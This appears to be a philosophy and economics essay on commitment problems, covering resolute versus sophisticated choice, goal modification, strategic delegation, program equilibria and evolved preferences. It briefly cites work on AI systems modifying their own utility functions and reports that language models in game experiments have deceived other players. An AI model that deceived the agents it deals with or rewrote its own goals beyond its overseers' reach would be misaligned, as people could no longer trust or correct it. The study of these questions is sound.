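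Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational, but he does require the agent to have good reason to believe that its way of choosing will succeed. This requirement helps the defender of resolute choice more than Verbeek seems to intend. In the desert, the resolute hitchhiker has good reason to expect 90, while the sophisticated hitchhiker has good reason to expect 0. Verbeek's main examples also involve agents whose preferences shift, so it is unclear which outcome is best for them. The hitchhiker ranks 90 above 0 throughout, so it is clear which of these outcomes is better for it.

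### Bratman's middle position

Michael Bratman thinks a rational agent should stand by some plans even when they conflict with its present preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that a planner should consider how she will see things once the plan is complete. Take someone who wants to save for retirement but on each payday prefers one more small indulgence. If she changes her plan whenever she prefers to, she will reach old age with no savings and regret it. On Bratman's theory, she should keep saving. He allows exceptions because regret can be misguided, but he doesn't think hers is.

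Bratman does not think anyone can rationally drink the toxin. A person may rank the alternatives she had in the past, but he thinks she must choose among "her alternatives from now on". His concern with regret does not support drinking either. Someone who takes the million dollars and does not drink the toxin will have nothing to regret the next day. The same is true of a hitchhiker that ends up with 100, or a deterrence agent that does not retaliate after an attack and gets 40 instead of 0. Bratman's planner can therefore resist temptation but, without some further motive, does no better in these three commitment problems than an agent that makes only sophisticated choices.

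This division matches many people's intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks it rational to keep giving in to temptation until the result is unacceptable, whereas philosophers disagree widely about the toxin puzzle. But Gauthier and McClennen can ask why the agent should look back only at its last act. A hitchhiker that has paid can look back at the whole journey and be glad that it is the kind of agent that pays, since otherwise it would have spent the night in the desert. To say that it should regret paying, Bratman has to compare paying only with the options it had once it got home, which again assumes separability, though only for cases where the agent's judgement has not shifted.

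### Can an agent form the intention at all?

Fumagalli calls an intention anomalous if carrying it out is part of the course of action with the best overall outcome, but is not the option with the best outcome when the time comes to act. Some philosophers think a rational agent can never form such an intention, and others think it always can. Fumagalli holds that it sometimes can, depending on how much control it has over its intentions.

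Fumagalli argues for this by replacing the toxin with a small payment. Suppose the billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who intends to hand back one dollar the next day. As before, the money arrives first, and the recipient can then change their mind. If rationality forbids acts that leave the agent worse off from then on, nobody can rationally intend to hand back the dollar, and a rational person forgoes $999,999. Fumagalli thinks this reduces the view to absurdity. His example shows how much money the view can make a person forgo, but it does not refute the view. Handing back the dollar still achieves nothing once the money has arrived, just as drinking the toxin would. Most of us would readily hand it back, but perhaps only because we dislike cheating more than losing a dollar. Fumagalli says that the payoffs can be adjusted to include such feelings, but the intuition that returning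 the dollar is rational is weaker when the person has no feelings about cheating and wants the dollar.

Fumagalli also considers the objection that an intention cannot "bootstrap a new reason into existence", as the philosopher John Broome puts it. If it could, we could give ourselves a reason to do anything just by intending to do it. Like Gauthier, Fumagalli answers that the reason for acting comes from the reasons for forming the intention, so an arbitrary decision gives us no reason to act. This answer deals with arbitrary decisions, but not with Gustafsson's objection that even good reasons for forming an intention may have expired.

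Other critics doubt that real people have enough control over their minds to form such intentions. Fumagalli replies that this is an empirical matter and that a large enough prize could make even a small chance worth taking. If someone had a 1 per cent chance of managing to intend to drink the toxin, and the effort was as bad for them as losing $100, a million-dollar prize would make it worth trying. Kavka and Parfit could agree, because they accept that it can be rational to try to acquire a motive, but they doubt that the motive makes the later act rational. Fumagalli also grants that an agent cannot rationally form an intention that it knows it is unable to form. An agent that is certain to choose afresh tomorrow may be in that position.

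### Why this leaves room for changing goals

If rationality requires separability, it rules out updateless choice as well as resolute choice, because an updateless agent gives weight to situations it knows it is not in. It permits MacIntosh's remedy, because an agent that has changed its goals still does what it most prefers at each step.

Gustafsson counts revising one's preferences as one of his six versions of resolute choice, but his objections to it are weak in a commitment problem. He says that if agents must replace their preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences were irrational. That may be true of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But preferring 100 to 90 is not irrational, and the hitchhiker is in trouble only because the driver can foresee what it will do. Gustafsson also says that the description of the problem should include the power to revise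 one's preferences as an extra option, along with what the agent loses by using it.

Once the description includes the option of changing its goals, a sophisticated hitchhiker will weigh that option like any other. If acquiring a dislike of cheating lowers its expected payoff by 5, leaving 85, it will make the change unless it can get a contract that lowers the payoff by less. With no contract available, it would change its goals as long as doing so lowered the payoff by less than 90. So the people who insist most firmly that an agent should always act on its present goals have the most reason to accept that it should sometimes replace them.

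An agent with no external commitment device might also take Parfit's drug or talk itself into a false belief in resolute choice. Either could get the hitchhiker home without changing its goals, but on the sophisticated view each works by damaging the agent's reasoning. Goal modification is the only remaining remedy that lets the agent see its situation accurately and choose rationally at every step. It works only if the agent can change what it wants, and the terms of the contract make that doubtful in the toxin case.

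## Is resolute choice a hidden change of goals?

Defenders of resolute choice hold that an agent can carry out its plan and keep its goals. Critics answer with a dilemma about the resolute deterrence agent, which launches its missiles after an attack. If it prefers launching to holding back, its preferences have changed, because it used to rank that outcome last, and resolute choice is the same remedy as MacIntosh's. If it does not, it is choosing what it likes less, which is irrational according to the orthodox theory.

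In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) raises the dilemma against Gauthier's disposition theory. If a disposition to cooperate doesn't change the agent's preferences, the agent will want to get rid of it as soon as the other player has chosen. The other player could rely on a disposition the agent couldn't get rid of, but MacIntosh thinks such a disposition would cause the agent to cooperate without giving it a reason to. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, he compares such dispositions to doomsday machines inside people's heads.

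MacIntosh was less sure how to interpret McClennen. In a footnote, he allowed that McClennen may have had different preferences in mind all along, in which case MacIntosh was developing McClennen's idea. But McClennen may have meant only that agents resolve to act differently, and MacIntosh had already argued that a resolution cannot make it rational to choose an option that serves one's preferences less well.

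What could a resolution be, if it is neither a new preference nor a mechanism? MacIntosh considers several accounts of intention, a closely related notion. If intending to retaliate means wanting to do a certain kind of thing and believing that retaliation is of that kind, the agent does not have that want. If it means making a promise to oneself, the promise gives the agent no reason to launch, because the agent cares only about reducing harm. If it means closing one's mind to the question, the agent has good reason to reopen it after an attack, because reconsidering would prevent pointless deaths.

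These objections assume that only the present effects of launching can count in its favour. That is separability again, and anyone who accepts separability will not find a commitment. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, quotes McClennen making the same point, that if earlier decisions have no force until the agent ratifies them again, being committed to a plan means nothing.

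### Preference as whatever one chooses

The charge of hidden goal change is easiest to make on a view that Verbeek attributes to Jon Elster. On this view, an agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if it chooses *x* when it could have either. An agent that launches must then have preferred launching, so every resolute agent that carries out an unwelcome plan has changed its preferences by definition. Many economists hold a similar view, called revealed preference theory.

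This settles the question by definition, which does not help MacIntosh. If preferring is just choosing, nobody can break the rule that an agent should choose what it prefers, so a hitchhiker who pays does not break it either. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, points out that anyone who treats preference as a disposition to choose needs another standard for judging choices. MacIntosh needs such a standard because he argues that an agent who launched with its old ranking intact would be irrational, and he can hardly argue this if he also thinks that no agent could do so.

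Verbeek follows Amartya Sen in rejecting Elster's view and treats preferences as comparative judgements of value. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), take preferences to be mental states that help cause choices. On either account, an agent might judge that 40 is better than 0 and launch anyway. We could not tell from the launch whether it had changed its mind about which outcome is better.

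### Piper's reading

Piper would escape the dilemma by arguing that not every passing preference is genuine. In one of her examples, Dennis is trying to diet, and his preferences are circular. At first he prefers dieting by willpower to having a dentist wire his jaws shut, then he prefers the wiring to breaking his diet, and later he prefers breaking his diet to dieting by willpower. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, someone who prefers an alternative most at one moment and least at the next has no genuine preference. A genuine preference is a ranking that the agent applies consistently over time, and Piper holds that acting on genuine preferences is acting resolutely in McClennen's sense. So if Dennis sticks to a consistent ranking that favours the diet, he is not acting against a genuine preference, and he need not have acquired a new one.

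McClennen justifies resoluteness by what both the earlier and the later self gain from it, but Piper thinks it can be justified without such a gain. In her example, Phoebe has resolved to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital, but when the day comes, it would cost her less overall to pay a limousine service to take him. Piper thinks Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because keeping her choices consistent preserves a unified self. Neither Piper nor McClennen relies on a taste for following rules.

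Consistency can help Dennis, whose rankings conflict. It does less for the hitchhiker, who ranks 100 above 90 and 90 above 0 both in the desert and at home. Those preferences are equally consistent whether it pays or keeps the money. Piper could answer that keeping the money is inconsistent with the promise, and she does argue that a resolute chooser keeps promises by definition. But that answer requires the act to be consistent with a commitment, and the critics had asked why a commitment should prevail over a preference. Piper appeals to the unity of the self. But if the hitchhiker values that unity for its own sake, it has a final goal that the payoffs of 90 and 100 left out, and paying may be what it most wants to do.

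### Preferring an outcome and preferring an act

A more promising reply distinguishes preferences among outcomes from preferences among acts. Thoma points out that rational choice theorists often assume, and seldom defend, that we should judge an agent's acts by its preferences among their outcomes. On that assumption, an agent that favours an act with a worse outcome has either made a mistake or reranked the outcomes. But an agent can also favour an act because it is part of a plan, while still ranking the act's outcome lower. The hitchhiker at home still thinks 100 is better than 90, but it favours paying because that completes the plan that got it home.

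Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, similarly distinguishes an agent's prior policy from its present ranking. He asks whether the policy can sometimes defeat the priority that the ranking normally has. If it does, the agent still has that ranking.

MacIntosh can give a good answer. After an attack, launching no longer serves anything the agent wanted under its original goal. If the agent still prefers to launch, it seems that it must prefer launching for its own sake, which is a new final goal.

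This argument does not allow for an attitude of favouring an act as part of a plan, but such an attitude may exist. It would lapse under different conditions from an ordinary final preference. Suppose the deterrence agent learns after the attack that the rival had locked itself into attacking. McClennen's agent may reconsider, because events have not gone as its plan assumed, whereas an agent that simply wanted to retaliate would go ahead. MacIntosh avoids that result by making an exception for undeterrable rivals, and he remarks that Gauthier would have to word his disposition just as carefully. A preference can therefore carry the same conditions as a plan, so we need other cases to tell them apart.

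### Bonuses and penalties

Some changes of goal would show before any attack. Suppose the agent comes to value retaliation and adds a bonus to the outcome in which it retaliates. Any bonus above 40 will make it launch. It might instead come to hate leaving an attack unanswered and subtract a penalty from that outcome.

| Outcome | Original goal | Bonus of 50 | Bonus of 120 | Penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
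| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 40 | 40 | 40 | −80 |
| Attack, then retaliation | 0 | 50 | 120 | 0 |

All three revised agents launch if a rival attacks them. But the agent with the bonus of 120 would rather be attacked, since it assigns a score of 120 to being attacked and launching in response, and only 100 to peace. The agent with the penalty never wants to be attacked, however large the penalty, because a penalty cannot raise the score of any outcome. A resolute agent with its original goal does not want to be attacked either, since it expects to end up with 0 if attacked.

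A smaller bonus would still affect how hard the agent tries to avoid war. Suppose a hotline between the two capitals would cut the chance of an attack by ten percentage points. For the resolute agent, an attack means getting 0 instead of 100, so the hotline is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. It is worth the same to the agent with the penalty. It is worth only 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 5 to the agent with a bonus of 50, and 0.1 × (100 − 120) = −2 to the agent with a bonus of 120, who would prefer not to have one.

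Resolute choice is therefore not a disguised bonus, but it could still be a disguised penalty, because the resolute agent and the agent with the penalty have behaved alike so far.

### The offer to disarm

MacIntosh asks whether an agent disposed to retaliate should give up that disposition after an attack if it could. Suppose both agents get a similar offer. The rival has attacked, the missiles are ready, and an outsider offers to disable them.

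The agent with the penalty of 120 refuses, because accepting would bring −80 and launching brings 0. It would give up as much as 80 to keep its missiles working. The resolute agent's answer depends on what it planned. If it planned to retaliate and to turn down any help in avoiding retaliation, it refuses for the same reason that it launches. But if it planned only to launch as long as its missiles worked, it can accept without breaking the plan. It does accept, because under its original goal accepting brings 40 and launching brings 0.

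A variation reverses the offer. The missiles have failed, and an ally offers to retaliate on the agent's behalf for a fee worth 5. The agent with the penalty pays, because −5 is better than −80. A resolute agent that planned only for its own missiles declines and keeps its 40.

Plans usually have gaps of this sort. In Verbeek's example, someone who has planned to attend a conference has not yet decided what to have for breakfast there. Decision theorists often assume that preferences are complete. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that, for any two alternatives, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent whose revised goal is complete therefore already has an attitude to the outsider's offer, even if it never imagined such an offer. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people's preferences are complete, but a gap in the revised ranking would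 not make the agent return to its old goal, which it no longer has. The resolute agent still has its old goal and uses it wherever its plan gives no instruction.

The two agents need to differ only where the plan gives no instruction, because wherever it gives one, a suitably worded penalty will produce the same act.

Whether the plan should have covered the offer depends on whether the rival can foresee it. If the rival can, and knows that the agent would accept, it has nothing to fear and attacks, leaving the agent with 40. A plan to refuse would have been worth 99, assuming that it gave the threat a 0.99 chance of working. But if the rival knows nothing of the outsider, the agent's response to the offer doesn't affect the rival's decision, so the agent does best to remain free to accept. If the outsider is sure to turn up after an attack, that freedom raises the plan's value from 99 to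 99.4, the same gain that an updateless agent would get from secretly disabling its missiles.

The agent may never have thought about such offers. Piper quotes McClennen's suggestion that an agent can consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. On this view, an agent that receives an unexpected offer should ask whether the rival could have been counting on it. This brings resolute choice close to updateless decision theory, whose policies cover every possible situation.

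An agent that changed its goals could imitate even this. It could acquire a penalty for failing to retaliate, with an exception for offers the rival could not have foreseen. MacIntosh's rule of smallest revision seems to require the exception, since the narrower penalty serves the original goal better. But the more carefully the agent words its new goal, the closer it comes to combining its old goal and its plan in a single ranking.

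### When the dispute is verbal

If the plan and the penalty would lead the agent to act the same way in every situation it could face, its rivals have no practical reason to care whether it is resolute or has changed its goals. The dispute is also verbal if one side uses "preference" to mean whatever the agent does on a given occasion.

Even revealed preference theorists have more evidence than a single launch. By Strohmaier and Messerli's definition, an agent strictly prefers one alternative to another only if it never chooses the other when both are available. The resolute agent whose plan did not cover the outsider's offer retaliates when nobody offers to disarm it but chooses not to when somebody does, so it has no strict preference for retaliating. A theorist could still say it has one by treating restraint with an outsider's help as a different outcome from restraint without it, but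 that writes the plan into the description of the outcomes.

The dispute is substantive when the plan doesn't cover every situation, because the agent's goals can then affect what it does. After a nuclear attack, millions of lives could depend on whether the agent accepts an offer that nobody foresaw. The dispute is also substantive if preferences are mental states, since agents that act alike may still hope for different things. If the missiles failed to fire, a resolute agent with its original goal would be relieved, while an agent that had come to want retaliation would be disappointed.

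The resolute agent's relief is awkward for both defenders and critics of resolute choice. It is good evidence that the agent has kept its goals, but it also confirms that the launch was the worse choice by those goals. Defenders should admit this and rely on McClennen's pragmatic argument instead.

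## What other agents can see: goals or policies

A new goal or policy has no effect on another agent that cannot detect it. A driver who expects to be cheated will leave a hitchhiker in the desert even if the hitchhiker fully intends to pay. Whether an agent should change its goals or adopt a policy therefore depends partly on how clearly other agents can see each one.

### How reliable detection must be

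Suppose the driver judges correctly with probability *p* whether the hitchhiker would pay, and is as likely to mistake a payer for a cheat as a cheat for a payer. A hitchhiker that would pay gets a lift with probability *p* and can expect 90*p*. One that would not pay gets a lift only if the driver misjudges it, and can expect 100(1 − *p*). Paying is the better policy when

90*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 10/19, or about 0.53, so the driver only needs to do slightly better than a coin toss. The earlier figure of one lie caught in ten applies to a driver who always believes a true promise. Both figures follow from the condition that the driver must be at least 11 per cent more likely to pick up a payer than a cheat.

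Deterrence demands more. If the rival reads the agent correctly with probability *p*, an agent that would retaliate gets 100 when the rival sees this and 0 when it does not, so it can expect 100*p*. An agent that would hold back gets 40 when the rival reads it correctly, and 100 when the rival wrongly fears retaliation. It can expect 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is 100 − 60*p*. Retaliating is the better policy when

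100*p* > 100 − 60*p*

This holds when *p* is above 0.625. The earlier threshold was 0.4 because, in that case, a rival always attacked an agent that was not ready to retaliate. If rivals sometimes mistake a peaceful agent for one that would retaliate, being peaceful has a higher expected payoff, so *p* must be higher for retaliation to be the better policy. If others can read an agent with an accuracy of 0.6, it should pay drivers, since the expected payoff is 54 if it pays and 40 if it doesn't. But it should not retaliate, since the expected payoff is 60 if it retaliates and 64 if it doesn't.

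These calculations include the accuracy of the driver's prediction but not the agent's goals. The driver might predict the hitchhiker's conduct from its face, its record or its known dislike of cheating. If the accuracy is below the threshold, neither remedy is worth adopting. An updateless hitchhiker would keep the money, and an agent of MacIntosh's kind would have no reason to acquire a dislike of cheating. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accordingly list partial observability among the conditions under which an AI system would want to change its goals for such reasons.

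### Firms that want more than profit

In the 1980s, the economists John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas studied firms whose owners choose their managers' goals. The theory is called strategic delegation. An owner who wants only profit may earn more of it by hiring a manager who wants something else.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms make *x* and *y* units, the first earns *x*(90 − *x* − *y*). The first firm's most profitable output is (90 − *y*)/2, and the second's is (90 − *x*)/2. If both maximise profit, each makes 30 units and earns 900.

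Now the first owner pays the manager as if every unit were worth an extra 22.5, and the rival sees the contract. The manager maximises *x*(112.5 − *x* − *y*) and so makes (112.5 − *y*)/2 units. The rival expects the first firm to make more, so it makes less. Both firms' rules are satisfied only when the first firm makes 45 units and the rival makes 22.5. The price is then 32.5, and the first firm earns 22.5 on each of its 45 units, or 1,012.5 in total.

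By the owner's standard, the manager is producing too many units. With the rival at 22.5, the firm could earn 1,139 by making 33.75 units. But the rival would not have cut back so far if the manager were known to choose that way. The owner solves this commitment problem by having a manager with a different goal.

A visible commitment to make 45 units would have solved the problem equally well. The rival's best reply to 45 units is 22.5, whether the firm makes them because its manager loves output, because a contract binds it or because it always follows its plans.

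If the rival cannot see the manager's contract and expects an ordinary profit-maximiser, it makes 30 units. The manager makes 41.25, and the firm's profit falls to 773, which is 127 less than if the owner had not changed the manager's goal.

| First firm | Second firm | Outputs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | Maximises profit | 30 and 30 | 900 | 900 |
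| Visibly values output at an extra 22.5 | Maximises profit | 45 and 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| Visibly committed to 45 units | Maximises profit | 45 and 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| Secretly values output at an extra 22.5 | Maximises profit | 41.25 and 30 | 773 | 562.5 |
| Visibly values output at an extra 18 | Visibly values output at an extra 18 | 36 and 36 | 648 | 648 |

The last row shows what happens when both owners choose their managers' goals. If the second manager values output at an extra *v* a unit, the first owner does best with a bonus of (90 − *v*)/4. Each bonus is the best reply to the other when both are 18. Each firm then makes 36 units and earns 648, less than the 900 each would have earned with ordinary managers. If only one firm went back to maximising profit, it would earn 576, so neither owner gains by switching alone.

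Sklivas found that this result depends on how firms compete. The owners' incentives make firms behave more competitively than ordinary profit-maximisers when managers choose quantities, as here, but more like a cartel when managers set prices. A firm known to want high output encourages its rival to produce less, while a firm known to want high prices encourages its rival to raise prices too.

The loss also depends on the example's limited range of goals, since an owner can only add a fixed bonus for each unit. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that with a wider range of contracts, whose terms everyone knows, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

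Hidden contracts are less useful as commitments. Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) shows that they cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would fully align the manager with the owner, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, a hidden contract can sometimes work, because a rival who can't see its terms can still infer that the owner had to give the manager unusual incentives for reasons other than commitment.

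### Policies that respond to policies

The two firms' combined profit would be highest if they made 45 units in total. If each made 22.5, each would earn 1,012.5. Ordinary profit-maximisers cannot keep to this arrangement, because each would gain by raising its output to 33.75. But suppose each firm can read the other's policy before producing, and both adopt the rule "make 22.5 if the other firm has this same rule, and otherwise make 30". A firm that switched to any other rule would face a rival making 30 units and could earn at most 900. Neither firm gains by switching, so each earns 1,012.5 without having to want anything except profit.

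In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts, and no player can gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) sets out his main theorem. In games with finitely many actions, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that some set of independent strategies would produce, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

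Tennenholtz's construction is fragile because it compares programs symbol by symbol. If one firm's programmer writes the same rule with a different variable name, the programs don't match and each makes 30 units. In later work, programs check what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. One kind cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report an earlier proof by Andrew Critch and others that two such programs do cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though neither can cooperate until it has proved that the other will.

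Cooper and his co-authors point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, so they prefer programs that simulate each other. In Oesterheld's 2019 version, a program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it runs the other program and cooperates if that program does. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain.

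In the market, such a program would make 22.5 units one time in ten without simulating the rival. Otherwise it would run the simulation and make 22.5 units if the simulated rival did, and 30 if not. Two firms that used this program would always make 22.5 units each. A rival that always made some other amount would face 22.5 units a tenth of the time and 30 the rest, so its average profit could be at most 923. The program has to run the rival's policy, but it doesn't need an analysis of that policy or any information about the rival's goals.

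A policy can also be useful when others see it only roughly. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) considers players who learn only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, a suitable set of classes lets the players come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each at least its guaranteed minimum. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code, as when a program can only be queried from outside. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, clearer information increased both how much cooperation could survive in equilibrium and how much emerged when successful programs multiplied.

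Real agents may not use this information so neatly. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models playing such games in experiments have both cooperated and deceived.

### What evolution favours

Kavka and MacIntosh disagreed about whether an agent can change its goals at will, but evolution can give an agent useful goals without the agent deciding anything. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush is embarrassing when it reveals a lie, but that being known to blush is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. In his model, selection favors tastes that bind people to acts that will later look unattractive, and the tastes that emerge are very different from those economists usually assume.

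Later models use what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. Each player acts on its own preferences, but its material payoff determines how fast its type spreads. The material payoff corresponds to the original goal in the commitment cases, and the evolved preferences to the revised goal.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) prove in *What to Maximize if You Must* that when players can see each other's preferences, a pure payoff-maximiser can almost always do better with some distortion of its goals. The distortion affects its material payoff directly, because it no longer chooses what is best for that payoff, and indirectly, because others respond to the change. Near the best choice, a small deviation lowers the payoff very little. If a manager in the market values output at an extra 1 a unit and the rival keeps producing 30, the firm loses only 0.25. If the rival sees the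 new goal and adjusts, the firm gains 9.8.

The result covers almost every game and almost every kind of distortion, but it shows only that *some* amount of the distortion will help, and that amount may be negative. For example, a little spite would usually hurt a player that a little altruism would help. The theorem therefore does not support changing one's goals at random.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, calculate which distortion survives in particular games. In one, a player that chooses *x* against another's *y* receives *x*(*a* − *by* − *x*), so a higher choice by one player helps the other if *b* is negative and harms it if *b* is positive. For values of *b* between −0.5 and 0.4, other than zero, the whole population comes to weight the other player's payoff by −*b*/(2 + *b*). If *b* is −0.4, each player values a gain to the other a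 quarter as much as a gain to itself. If *b* is 0.25, each would give up a little of its own payoff to reduce the other's. Altruistic players end up with higher payoffs than two selfish players would, while spiteful players end up with lower ones, like the two owners who both hired output-loving managers.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2007 paper that allowed every possible preference. They found that when preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if its members get an efficient outcome with each other. The argument relies on a "secret handshake". If every firm in a population makes 36 units and earns 648, a newcomer could make 36 units against the old firms but 22.5 against other newcomers. It would earn 648 against the old firms and 1,012.5 against other newcomers, so its type would spread.

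All of these gains depend on other players being able to see an agent's preferences. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that when players never see each other's preferences, preferences for one's own material payoff are stable in almost any standard setting, provided that the population interacts in many separate groups. A hidden distortion cannot influence how others act, so its only effect is to lower the player's own payoff. Heifetz and his co-authors examine players who misjudge their prospects and whose preferences are visible in only some encounters. The surviving bias shrinks as those encounters become rarer, and vanishes only if preferences are never visible or the players' choices do not affect each other.

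The accuracy of a signal about other players' preferences can matter more than how often it appears. Dekel and his co-authors found that a signal that fully reveals preferences can destabilise an ordinary equilibrium even if it is very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that a nearly uninformative signal leaves every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse) stable, however often the signal appears. The market example suggests why. A firm that makes 22.5 units when it thinks it has met its own kind gains 112.5 if it is right and loses 56 if the other firm makes the usual 30. If its kind is rare and its signal is mostly noise, it will nearly always be wrong.

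Hidden goals can still spread if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, find that the stable preference is then a mixture of selfishness and a concern to do what would be best if everyone did the same. In the market, two firms that weighted these equally would each make about 25.7 units and earn about 992. Each firm gains because its rival is likely to have the same disposition, not because it has influenced its rival by showing what it wants, so this is not a commitment.

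When goals are visible, agents also have a reason to fake them. Heifetz and his co-authors note that if anyone could signal a useful disposition without any drawback, others would ignore the signal and behaviour would return to the ordinary equilibrium. Following Frank, they suggest that faking may have a biological drawback. For example, someone who could suppress a blush might also react more slowly to predators. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, models the ability to feign preferences as evolving along with the preferences. Which populations are stable depends on how much the extra brainpower reduces fitness.

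### Does evolution favour goals over policies?

Most of these models compare one set of preferences with another and do not let a player simply commit to an act, so they cannot show that changed preferences are better than commitments. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds players that always perform a fixed act, whatever the other player wants. A population of altruistic or spiteful players can still be stable in a weak sense, but players with suitable fixed acts can enter it and do equally well.

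The same thing happens in the market. A firm that visibly commits to making 36 units earns 648 against a manager with a bonus of 18, the same as it would earn with an identical manager of its own. No other commitment or bonus would earn the firm more against that manager.

The paper then subtracts a penalty for complexity from players' payoffs. In a single game, computing a best reply takes more thought than repeating an act, and even a tiny penalty favours players that always perform the ordinary equilibrium act. Across several games, a player with a separate act for each has more to learn and store. When the penalty for each extra rule was large enough, the simulated populations usually settled on players with a single altruistic or spiteful preference that they applied in every game.

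This is an advantage of goals over long lists of acts, but an updateless agent does not need such a list. Its way of choosing may still take more computation than acting on a simple dislike of cheating, especially for an animal. The simulations did not include such an agent, so they don't show which would do better.

### When a policy is not enough

A policy can achieve whatever a new goal achieves through the agent's conduct, in both the market and deterrence cases. For example, a manager with a bonus of 22.5 follows the rule "produce half the difference between 112.5 and the rival's output", and a profit-maximising manager could follow the same rule. If others respond only to what the agent does or would do, both managers bring about the same outcome, so the owner has no reason to prefer either.

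This assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness, fails if somebody rewards a goal for its own sake. The man who will give you five marbles if you come to want exactly five does not care what you do afterwards, so no policy will get you the marbles unless it includes changing what you want. A more ordinary example is a woman who wants her friends to care about her. A man who resolved to treat her exactly as a friend would, but felt nothing for her, would not give her what she wanted, even if she could rely on him to keep that resolution.

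Such people can give an agent a good reason to change its goals, but they do not create a commitment problem in the usual sense, because the marbles do not depend on whether the agent will later do something it would rather not do. Rewards of this kind also do not favour change in general, since another eccentric might reward people for keeping the goals they have.

An observer who cares only about conduct can also favour agents with a changed goal if goals are easier to see than policies. Suppose the driver can tell with 90% accuracy whether a hitchhiker hates cheating, but cannot tell whether one that does not hate it would keep its word. She then picks up only hitchhikers that seem to hate cheating.

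| Hitchhiker | Chance of a lift | Expected score under the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old goal and would pay | 0.1 | 9 |
| Keeps its old goal and would not pay | 0.1 | 10 |
| Comes to hate cheating and would pay | 0.9 | 81 |

Here the hitchhiker should change its goal if doing so loses it less than 71 on the original scale. Adopting a policy of paying would not work instead, because the driver cannot tell that policy from one of keeping the money. The updateless hitchhiker recognises this and, if it cannot change its goal, does best not to pay.

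The driver rewards the hatred of cheating only because she wants the fare. She loses a fare whenever she leaves behind a hitchhiker that kept its old goal but would pay, so she has a reason to learn to read policies if she can. If she could read them with an accuracy of 0.9, such a hitchhiker could also expect 81, and the case for changing goals would disappear.

In many everyday encounters, people's feelings are probably easier to read than their plans, because feelings can show in reactions that are hard to control, such as blushing. A firm's owner can publish a manager's pay contract more easily than every production plan the firm might adopt. Knowing an agent's goal can also help an observer predict what the agent will do in situations that nobody has planned for.

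To predict an agent's behavior from its goal, an observer also has to know what the agent believes and how it chooses. A rival that reads a manager's contract still has to trust that the manager will act on it. A program that can run its opponent's code can instead observe the opponent's behavior directly. Even without access to the code, an observer who can question an agent about many possible situations may learn more about its policy than about its goals.

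## Threats, bargaining and races to commit

In most of the cases so far, only the agent makes a commitment. The driver and the nuclear rival just respond to what they expect the agent to do. When both sides can commit, a commitment that works well against a flexible opponent can be disastrous if the opponent has made the same one.

Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that must divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they cannot agree. We can assume that they would split the money evenly if neither had altered its goal. If one has altered its goal so that receiving less than 80 dollars would be dreadful for it, its opponent sees this and settles for 20. If both have altered their goals in this way, neither will accept the 20 dollars the other would leave it, and both get nothing.

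| | Opponent is flexible | Opponent demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is flexible | 50 | 20 |
| Agent demands 80 | 80 | 0 |

If the opponent demands 80 with probability *x*, demanding 80 is worth 80(1 − *x*) and being flexible is worth 20*x* + 50(1 − *x*). Demanding 80 is better when *x* is below 0.6.

These figures don't depend on why an agent refuses less than 80. A resolute agent may want only money but have planned to turn down any smaller offer, and an updateless agent may have a policy of doing the same. Flexible opponents will give in to either, and two such agents will deadlock, just as if the agents had come to hate small shares. The only difference is that a resolute agent, which still wants only money, would welcome any way out of the deadlock that its plan left open.

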